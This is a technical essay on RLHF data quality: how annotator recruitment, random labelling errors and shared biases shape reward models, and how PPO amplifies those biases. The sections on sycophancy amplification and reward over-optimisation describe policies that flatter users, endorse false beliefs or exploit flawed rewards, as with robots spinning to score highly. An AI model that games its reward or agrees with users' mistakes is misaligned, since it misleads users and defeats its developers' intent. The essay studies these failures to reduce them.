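Crowd workers on an open platform are not a representative sample of the public, though they are sometimes treated as a stand-in for it. They have chosen to do paid online tasks, and a few of them may do most of the work, as happened at Anthropic. A developer can still claim that their judgments are useful evidence, but it has a much weaker claim to have let the public decide.

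Coyne also distinguishes representative groups, which match the population's proportions, from diverse groups, which contain a wide range of relevant differences. If a minority makes up 1% of the population, a representative panel of 100 would include about one member of it, who might never see the one answer that insults or endangers people like them. A developer trying to discover harms would therefore do better to recruit more people from that minority than its share of the population. But if the developer wanted the public to decide a rule, it would need to match the population's proportions or weight the votes to restore them.

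Neither kind of recruitment achieves much if the developer keeps only the majority label or trains a reward model that cannot distinguish a divided public from a united one. The developer must also be open about which role the annotators have. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its annotators' independence while correcting them whenever they disagree with it, and so appear to share responsibility for decisions it still makes alone.

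Coyne advises having people who know medicine check doses, a representative group settle political questions and the developer's own annotators choose the tone. Meta's separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety were a small step toward this division, though the same kind of annotator applied both. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to friendliness, and could base that decision on its own preference, on evidence or on a public vote.

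## What labelling errors do to the reward model

Annotators sometimes choose the wrong label even when a comparison has a correct one. Anthropic hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for less checking, while Meta tried to prevent mistakes with tests and guidelines. A larger dataset tends to average out random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that annotators share.

### Random error shrinks the gaps between scores

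Let P be the chance that a careful annotator prefers answer A to answer B. Suppose annotators also press the wrong button in a share ε of comparisons, whatever the answers are. A vote for A then comes either from someone who prefers A and records it correctly, or from someone who prefers B and slips:

observed preference for A = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

The reward model learns the score gap that reproduces the observed preference. If the true gap between A and B is 2, the true probability P of preferring A is σ(2), or 0.88. If annotators flip one label in five, the observed preference falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.73, which corresponds to a gap of 0.99. This is about half the true gap, but A still scores higher. The order stays correct as long as the error rate ε is below one half, because the observed preference is then above 50% whenever P is.

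| True gap | Learned gap, 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |

Labelling errors shrink large reward gaps the most. With 20% of labels flipped, the observed preference for one answer over another can never exceed 80%, so no learned gap can exceed 1.39. The reward model can still rank better answers above worse ones, but it is less able to distinguish a slightly worse answer from a terrible one.

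People make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that annotators choose the better answer with probability σ(β × gap), where β is their ability. An annotator with a β of zero guesses, and one with a very large β is almost always right. Errors then fall mostly on close pairs, and the reward model learns β times each true gap, so all gaps shrink in the same proportion and the answers again stay in the right order. Both results assume plenty of comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them.

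### Turning agreement into accuracy

A developer seldom knows ε but can estimate it from the agreement rate. Suppose every pair has a correct label, and two annotators each choose it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with its researchers on 63% of comparisons. This implies that the workers were right about 75% of the time if the two groups were equally accurate, or 63% if the researchers were always right.

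These figures are only illustrative. The same formula gives an accuracy of 87% for InstructGPT's unscreened annotators, though shared mistakes may have raised their agreement. The estimate can also be too high when some pairs are harder than others. If annotators are right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, and half the pairs are hard, their true accuracy is 75%, but their agreement rate of 70.5% implies 82%. The estimate can also be too low, because careful people can disagree about a close pair without either making a mistake, and the formula counts all such disagreement as error.

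### Labelling new pairs or relabelling old ones

Suppose a developer's annotators are right 75% of the time. It could have three of them judge each pair and keep the majority's choice, which would be right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

Three such annotators together would therefore be as accurate as one who is right 84% of the time. But the developer could instead have used those three judgements to label three different pairs.

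A label's value depends on how much information it gives about the score gap between two responses. For close pairs, P is roughly 1/2 plus a quarter of the gap. Random flips at rate ε multiply that slope by (1 − 2ε) and leave the chance variation in votes about the same. Information grows with the square of the slope, so a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.68², or 0.46, at 84% accuracy and 0.5², or 0.25, at 75%. A majority vote of three 75% judgements on the same pair produces one 84% label, which is worth about 1.85 labels at 75%. Using those three judgements on three new pairs gives three 75% labels and covers more prompts.

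Under the same assumptions, (1 − 2ε)² equals the agreement rate corrected for chance, so InstructGPT's 0.45 and Anthropic's 0.26 are rough estimates of what one label was worth. By that estimate, an InstructGPT label was worth about 1.7 times as much as an Anthropic one.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) proves a similar result for labelling in general. With a fixed budget and unlimited examples, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly, if workers' quality exceeds a threshold. Khetan's method estimates each worker's quality from how often their labels disagree with the model being trained, so it doesn't need repeated labels. The experiments used images rather than preference comparisons.

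Labelling new pairs is better than relabelling old ones when new prompts and answers are cheap, as they usually are when a model writes the answers. This holds even if errors aren't fully independent. In the example with easy and hard pairs, the majority of three is right only 78% of the time, which makes relabelling even less worthwhile. Relabelling is still useful for building a reliable test set, finding careless workers and identifying contested pairs.

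When a developer relabels comparisons, keeping only the majority's choice can exaggerate the preference that the reward model learns. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of disagreement, describe keeping only the majority's choice as standard practice. If 73% of careful annotators prefer the short answer about why the sky is blue, a majority of three will choose it 82% of the time, and the reward model will learn a gap of 1.5 instead of 1. Using all three votes as separate comparisons avoids this.

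If better annotators only reduced random error, the benefit might be modest. Raising annotator accuracy from 75% to 84% would be worth slightly less than doubling the dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured the gain from doubling the data, using four public datasets. Reward-model accuracy rose most on PKU-SafeRLHF, by an average of 2.4–4.7% per doubling depending on the model. They also cite an estimate of 1.1% for OpenAI's summary comparisons.

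Clearer preferences may help in a way that the count of labels misses. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study regret, the reward lost by picking the answer that the reward model rates highest instead of the one that is truly best. They prove an upper limit on regret that is proportional to

(squared error in the scores)^(1 / (3 − 2α))

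where α measures how clearly people prefer the best answer. If α is near 0, cutting the squared error to an eighth only halves the limit. If α is near 1, it cuts the limit to about an eighth. Guidelines that settle borderline cases could therefore make each further improvement in the reward model more useful. But this is a result about the worst case, and guidelines can also make preferences clear by imposing a choice that users would dispute.

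### Shared bias does not average out

Now suppose annotators make no random errors, but treat every long answer as if its score were b points higher. Let t be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The chance that they prefer A is then

σ((r(A) + b × t(A)) − (r(B) + b × t(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r + bt in place of r. The biased choices fit it perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal the bias, and the reward model learns r + bt as if it were quality.

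In the example about the sky, the short, correct answer A scores 1 point above the longer, mistaken answer B, so careful annotators choose A 73% of the time. If b is 1.5, B moves half a point ahead and only 38% choose A. With 100 votes on such a pair, the reward model would estimate a gap of about −0.5, give or take 0.2. Collecting 10,000 votes would reduce the uncertainty to 0.02 but leave the estimate at −0.5. Majority voting would increase the error, because a majority of three biased annotators would choose A only 32% of the time.

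Annotators' biases can cancel out if they point in different directions. If half the annotators favour long answers and the other half favour short ones equally strongly, their choices will look much like random error. This is the best argument for a varied crowd, since a training programme can teach everyone the same mistake. But most people share some biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people tend to prefer longer answers, including a study that found this preference in Anthropic's crowd-labelled data.

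Annotators may also favour flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses pairs in which only one answer endorses the user's stated view. If annotators favour endorsement on average, a Bradley-Terry reward model will give the endorsing answers higher average scores, as long as the bias is larger than the model's own average error on such pairs. The paper predicts that this bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Meta's and Anthropic's annotators both did this, so Meta's entry tests would not necessarily have protected it from the bias.

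In most reward models, b is hidden among billions of parameters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes it visible by building a reward model from rubric items, each with its own coefficient. The researchers instructed Google's Gemma model to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then fitted the reward model to Gemma's preferences. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the coefficient for sycophancy was positive.

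### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Their results are less reassuring than their conclusion that performance "remains unaffected" until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data kept only 78.9%. If its peak accuracy were 70%, it would now be right about 55% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the model would have lost most of what it had learned.

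HelpSteer2's annotators graded each preference on a seven-level scale. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some of these grades with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks that measure how often a model scores the better of two answers higher.

| Share of labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
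| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Replacing half the labels with random grades reverses only about 21% of them, because a random grade reverses a clear preference three times in seven. The damage also depended on the subject. With half the labels replaced, accuracy fell from 0.897 to 0.878 on RewardBench's safety questions and from 0.728 to 0.636 on its harder chat questions. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, since accuracy on reasoning questions was higher with 75% of labels replaced than with 50%.

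In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved grades one level up or down the scale. Even when they moved every grade, the RewardBench score was 0.846. They call this "systematic shift noise", but they chose the direction at random each time. A one-level move also never reversed a preference. The result suggests that annotators needn't use a grading scale in exactly the same way, but it provides little evidence about shared bias.

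Labelling errors can leave accuracy unchanged because it depends only on which answer scores higher. If random flips shrink the gap between two answers' scores from 2 to 0.99, accuracy stays the same, even though the reward model's predicted preference drops from 88% to 73%. Accuracy falls once the gaps are so small that ordinary estimation error can reverse them, which happens first on close pairs. PPO uses the scores themselves, so the smaller gaps may affect PPO more than they affect accuracy.

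In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured both effects on Anthropic's data. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But a small reward model's average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at about 33%. The formula for random flips predicts halving at 25% for very close pairs and at a lower error rate for clear ones. The small model's result fits this prediction. The larger model's gap halved at a higher error rate than predicted, possibly because a single pass through the data didn't bring its scores to their final values.

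Flipped labels should also make the reward model too cautious. It would predict that 73% of people prefer an answer when 88% of careful people do. But Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels in one dataset reduced calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual preference rates, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, so making it more cautious brought its predictions closer to the truth. A model that predicts 50% for every pair would have no calibration error in their test, so a low figure doesn't prove that the labels were good.

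Random errors can also make a reward model rely more on surface features. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were flipped. This may be because length is easy to learn, even when errors obscure subtler signs of quality. If so, random error can strengthen an existing bias, although the simple formula treats error and bias as separate.

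Errors did far more damage on close pairs. When Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, it nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu reversed every close pair rather than a random selection, so the errors all counted against whatever subtle qualities people had noticed. This is closer to a systematic bias than to occasional carelessness, so the result may not conflict with the idea that misranking two nearly equal answers does little harm.

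More data may still make up for random labelling errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this with simulated preferences. About a third of its 300,000 labels differed from the error-free ones, yet the results followed the same trend as with error-free labels, only less tightly. The paper suggests that averaging out the errors takes more comparisons.

### How many labels are wrong in public datasets

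In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program called Cleanlab to look for suspicious labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data | People | 39.0% |
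| SHP, answers from Reddit | People | 47.8% |

Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong, and 39% is too high to be the rate of random error in Anthropic's data. If 39% of labels were random errors, which a reward model cannot predict, even a perfect model would match only 61% of the labels held back for testing, but Anthropic's final reward model matched 67–74%.

The method may explain the discrepancy. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in Anthropic's dataset, exactly twice its number of training pairs, so the program apparently evaluated each answer separately. A rejected answer can be good if the chosen one is better, but a program that treats every rejected answer as bad would count it as a mistake. HelpSteer's annotators rated answers one at a time, which avoids this problem.

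Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, kept the pairs together and got a lower figure. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, shuffling it each time, and averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. For about 25% of pairs, the rejected answer had the higher average score. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but others may have reflected qualities that all ten models missed.

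Wu also tested how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty workers on Prolific each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's data. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. They didn't object in 91% of these cases. Many of their original preferences were probably weak, though not necessarily wrong. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

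### Correcting the labels

If a developer knows the rate of random flips, it can correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The same correction works for the Bradley-Terry loss:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

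When A scores 1 point above B, a vote for A has a loss of 0.31 and a vote for B has a loss of 1.31. With ε at 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If the true label is A, annotators record A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the loss without labelling errors.

The correction restores the size of the gaps but does not recover the information lost to the errors. Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies chance variation, and the formula is undefined at ε = 0.5, where labels are random. The guide suggests that ε usually lies between 0.05 and 0.2. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues similarly assumed that 10% of responses were random, which is equivalent to flipping 5% of them.

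Researchers have also tried to identify individual mistakes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted Anthropic's pairs by the average score gap from their ten reward models. Reward models trained only on the lowest fifth did worse than chance on validation data. When the researchers reversed those labels and retrained, accuracy improved substantially. Models learned almost nothing from the next fifth, as one would expect if people had labelled those pairs at random.

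As a check, the researchers compared the original labels with GPT-4's. The two matched for only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest average gaps, compared with 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. This supports reversing the labels in the lowest group, but GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases.

Individual labels are harder to judge. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a method that estimates the probability that each label is wrong. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, it gave the flipped labels an average probability of 0.47 and the others 0.20. Given one flipped and one unflipped label, it would rate the flipped one as more likely to be wrong about 73% of the time. These estimates are useful for giving doubtful labels less weight, but reversing every suspicious label would also reverse many correct ones.

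Pan and colleagues added errors to the labels in three datasets, then compared 15 existing correction methods with their own, which leaves out labels that contradict those of similar examples. All of them predicted the original labels more accurately than ordinary training did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the new method reduced the average squared error from 0.089 to 0.057.

None of this shows that such methods can remove a bias that annotators share, and they may strengthen it. If most annotators favour long answers, a careful annotator who chooses a short, correct one will seem to be wrong, and the software may reverse or discard that label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, and that systematic errors could make it fail.

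Someone must therefore name a bias before it can be removed. *From Constitutions to Control* suggests forbidding the reward model from giving undesirable traits positive coefficients. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead trains reward models further on examples designed to counter specific biases. Before this training, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged across the biases studied. The training reduced this by only 6.9 percentage points.

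Correcting for length bias can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Unlike a general length penalty, a trained annotator can judge in each case whether the extra length is useful.

### Did better labels make HelpSteer2 better?

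*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as evidence that careful labelling matters more than quantity. Nvidia collected ratings of answers to some 10,000 prompts, with at least three people rating each answer. Nvidia and its vendor clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. They discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement between annotators on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

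The researchers then trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on four datasets and tested it on RewardBench.

| Training data | Overall score | Harder chat questions | Older test sets, not in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 80.3 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| Anthropic's crowd-labelled data | 73.9 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 59.7 | 67.7 |

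HelpSteer2 has a large lead in the overall score, even though Anthropic's dataset contains about 15 times as many pairs. But the datasets also have different prompts and answers, and HelpSteer2's answers came from newer and more varied models. The researchers chose the learning rate using HelpSteer2 and applied it to the other datasets. HelpSteer2 came last on the older test sets.

The original HelpSteer's results are especially hard to explain by the choice of annotators. Nvidia screened its 200 annotators and gave them guidelines that it later adapted for HelpSteer2, yet the reward model trained on HelpSteer scored lower than the one trained on Anthropic's crowd-labelled data. HelpSteer had only one rating per answer, and its answers were about a third as long as HelpSteer2's. Repeated ratings, better filtering or better answers could each account for part of HelpSteer2's improvement.

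Comparisons across different base models are even less informative about the annotators, because the score can rise with no change in the labels. When Nvidia trained its own 340-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, the score rose from 88.8 to 92.0 with the same labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 92.4 for a newer version of Llama trained on the same ratings.

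HelpSteer2-Preference added direct comparisons of the same answers, with three to five annotators for most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, then dropped pairs with widely spread judgements or no clear winner. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of this increase was inevitable because removing disagreement raises agreement, and the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels were more accurate.

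Skywork-Reward-V2 offers stronger evidence that quantity alone is not enough. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked comparisons to their small starting set and saw almost no improvement. Yet a reward model trained on 290,000 checked comparisons beat the best earlier open model. Random errors should largely have averaged out over 12 million comparisons, so the unchecked data probably had other faults, such as biases shared by the AI models that produced most of it, or prompts and answers that taught the reward model little.

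## How PPO turns annotation bias into model behaviour

A reward model learns to score its annotators' shared biases as if they were quality. PPO then makes the policy more likely to write whatever scores higher, and repeats this update hundreds of times, so a bias that changes only a few of the annotators' choices can end up in most of a chatbot's answers.

### One PPO update

Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story. The policy writes two kinds of answer that give the same advice, but one kind begins by telling the user how talented they are. Careful annotators would rate the two equally, but the annotators whose labels trained the reward model favoured flattery, so the reward model gives the plain answer 1.0 and the flattering one 1.5. At the start, the policy writes each kind half the time. An update then has five steps.

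1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer. The bias enters here, as an extra half point for flattery.
3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty, β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π(y) is the chance that the current policy writes answer y and π₀(y) is the chance that the starting model would. At first the two are equal and the penalty is zero.
4. The program subtracts the reward it expected for this prompt, which a second network has learned to predict. The difference is called the advantage. Here the expected reward is 1.25, so the flattering answer has an advantage of +0.25 and the plain one −0.25. Without the bias, both advantages would be zero.
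5. The program adjusts the policy to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

PPO limits the last step by clipping. Let ρ be an answer's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. With a clip threshold of 0.2, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where the clip function replaces any value of ρ outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. For the flattering answer, this quantity rises from 0.25 at ρ = 1 to 0.30 at ρ = 1.2 and then stays flat, so the program gains nothing by going further. But clipping never changes the sign of A. At the next update the policy writes new answers, ρ starts again from 1, and the flattering answers can gain another 20%. At that pace, a habit found in 1% of answers would spread to half of them in 22 updates. Actual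 steps are usually smaller, and PPO applies the limit to each token rather than to whole answers, but every step can go the same way.

### Llama 2's settings

Meta had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, but PPO requires a single score. Touvron and colleagues used the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise they used the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The helpfulness score was not used on tagged prompts, so it could not offset any excess caution in the safety model.

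Meta then whitened the scores, shifting and rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Random labelling errors shrink the gaps between scores, which would otherwise make the KL penalty relatively stronger and keep the policy closer to the starting model. Whitening widens the gaps again, but it doesn't remove a bias that annotators share, because it multiplies the bias and the real differences in quality by the same factor.

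The KL penalty's weight β was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. Each iteration used 512 answers, split into eight small batches with one update per batch. The policy could therefore change only a little between writing an answer and learning from it, so clipping probably seldom mattered. Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations, which took 18 to 37 hours for the largest model at about 330 seconds per iteration.

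Meta trained the first four of Llama 2's five RLHF versions using only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and the developer fine-tunes it on the one the reward model scores highest. For the fifth, Meta applied PPO to a model that had already gone through rejection sampling.

Rejection sampling also selects for bias. Suppose half the answers flatter, flattery adds 0.5 points to an answer's score, and all other differences in score follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of two answers will flatter 57% of the time, the highest of 10 about 68%, and the highest of 100 about 78%. Meta used only its 70-billion-parameter model for rejection sampling and trained the smaller models on the highest-scoring answers, so the smaller models could pick up the reward model's bias before PPO began.

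### How far a small bias can go

PPO has no more reason to change the policy once the KL penalty cancels the difference in score. For answers A and B this happens when

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))]

If this holds for every pair of answers, then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

so the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

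A bias of 0.5 makes annotators choose the flattering answer in 62% of otherwise equal pairs. The table shows how often the ideal policy would write a flattering answer.

| β | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If the policy starts out equally likely to give either response, it reproduces the annotators' bias exactly at β = 1 and exaggerates it at any lower value. Whitening changed the units of Llama 2's reward scores, so its β values can't be compared directly with these. But even if whitening had halved the bias to 0.25, the bias would still have been 25 times the larger of Meta's two β values, 0.01.

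The KL penalty gives little protection against this kind of habit, because it depends on how far the whole policy has moved, and a stylistic habit moves it only slightly. If the model goes from flattering in half of its answers to flattering in all of them, the penalty is 0.69 × β, or 0.007 points at β = 0.01, while the average score rises by 0.25. Even if the model started by flattering in only 1% of answers, the penalty would be only about 0.05 points, for a gain of nearly 0.5.

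A bias reverses the policy's choice only if it outweighs the difference in quality. If the flattering answer were a full point worse, PPO would still push against it. But a model can word the same advice in many ways, so there are always nearly equal answers, and a bias can determine which one PPO favours. Touvron and colleagues saw something similar when people comparing Llama 2 with ChatGPT preferred Llama 2 for its style on some factual questions that both had answered correctly.

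In practice, training runs stop well short of the ideal policy. Meta used a very low learning rate, and even 400 iterations gave the policy only about 205,000 answers to learn from. PPO can also reinforce a habit only when it appears in the policy's answers, and a habit in 1% of answers appears about five times in a batch of 512. Meta decided when to stop each run based on results on held-out prompts.

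Early stopping limits good changes along with bad ones, and it can't detect a bias that also affects the score on the held-out prompts. Meta checked its reward models against a more general one trained on varied public data, and had not yet seen the scores diverge from people's preferences. That check is reassuring about faults specific to Meta's own reward models, but less so about a bias towards long or flattering answers, which the public data may well share.

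### When optimisation increases agreement

Flattery does less harm than agreeing with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, gives the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. Muscle can't turn into fat, so a good answer corrects the user.

Shapira and colleagues prove when optimisation makes agreement more common. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the formulas below are converted. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. For the ideal policy,

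change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over them. This follows from the formula for the ideal policy, which weights each answer by e^(r/β) / Z. If p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers, then

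change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

With p = 0.5, β = 1 and a bias of 0.5, this is 0.25 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.32 = 0.12, which is the rise from 50% to 62% in the table.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the amplification, but this is true only while optimisation is fairly weak. At β = 0.1, the same bias raises agreement from 1% to 60%.

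Weak optimisation shifts the policy towards whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward, but under strong optimisation a few exceptional answers can determine the direction. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and at β = 2 the policy agrees more often, but at β = 1 the excellent corrections outweigh them and agreement falls. Annotators who recognise an outstanding correction and reward it strongly could therefore do good out of proportion to their number of votes, although a few very high-scoring flattering answers could do disproportionate harm in the same way.

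If the Bradley-Terry model fits annotators' choices, they pass on a preference for agreement to the reward model when their average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are above zero. For each pair in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, the log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the average is −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction on average.

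To see how common such a bias is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or doubts about a correct answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30–40% of the prompts. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so the annotators who supplied the reward models' training data can't have generally preferred agreement to accuracy.

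The researchers then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with users' mistakes on prompts where agreeing earned a higher reward and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the model it started from. This result is weaker evidence because it comes from one pair of models and doesn't isolate the annotators' bias. The scores may also partly reflect style, since the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer and did not control for length.

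As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, where

λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. If every agreeing answer gets an undeserved 0.5 points and the answers are otherwise equal, λ is exactly 0.5. The correction returns agreement to the starting model's rate and otherwise stays as close as possible to the policy that ordinary training would produce. It doesn't reduce any sycophancy that the starting model already had.

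The researchers did not test the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose the best of several answers. The correction also requires a way to detect agreement, and a policy trained with the penalty might learn to endorse a belief through selective framing that the detector misses. Annotators with the time and knowledge to check would also have to identify which beliefs are false.

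### Reward models that pass their tests and fail in training

A reward model can score well on held-out comparisons and still produce a useless policy, so a developer may not notice a bad reward model from its accuracy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots for which they knew the true reward. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

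| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because the reward model gave slightly higher scores to fast movement, which was weakly correlated with success in the training data. This hardly affected comparisons between ordinary movements, but the policy could get a very high score by spinning far faster than anything in the data.

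Tien and colleagues also added errors to the preferences, in one test by flipping 10% of the labels. The reward models' accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply, perhaps because the errors made accidental patterns harder to rule out. These experiments used small networks to control robots and omitted the usual KL penalty, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots. In a test that added a version of that penalty, it didn't help, and the robots learned to exploit it too.

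In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the classic result for language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its choices. As optimisation moved the policy further from its starting point, the learned reward models' score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

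*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how annotation bias can turn into model behaviour. A model can write three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature. If only the rare, bad answer has that feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the least acceptable answer gets the highest reward.

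| β | Share of the bad answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mostly moves from the mediocre answer to the good one, so it improves. Once it no longer gives the mediocre answer, it moves to the bad one. The reward rises throughout. Annotators might rarely have seen the bad answer, since the starting model wrote it only one time in 50.

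More comparisons allow a developer to optimise further before this happens, but not by much. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Moving the policy further than about ln M brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data raises that limit by only 0.69. Meta had nearly nine times as many comparisons as Anthropic, and by this rule they would support only about 9% more improvement, other things being equal. The formula matched the paper's experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It allows for random error in the labels, but not for a bias that all annotators share.

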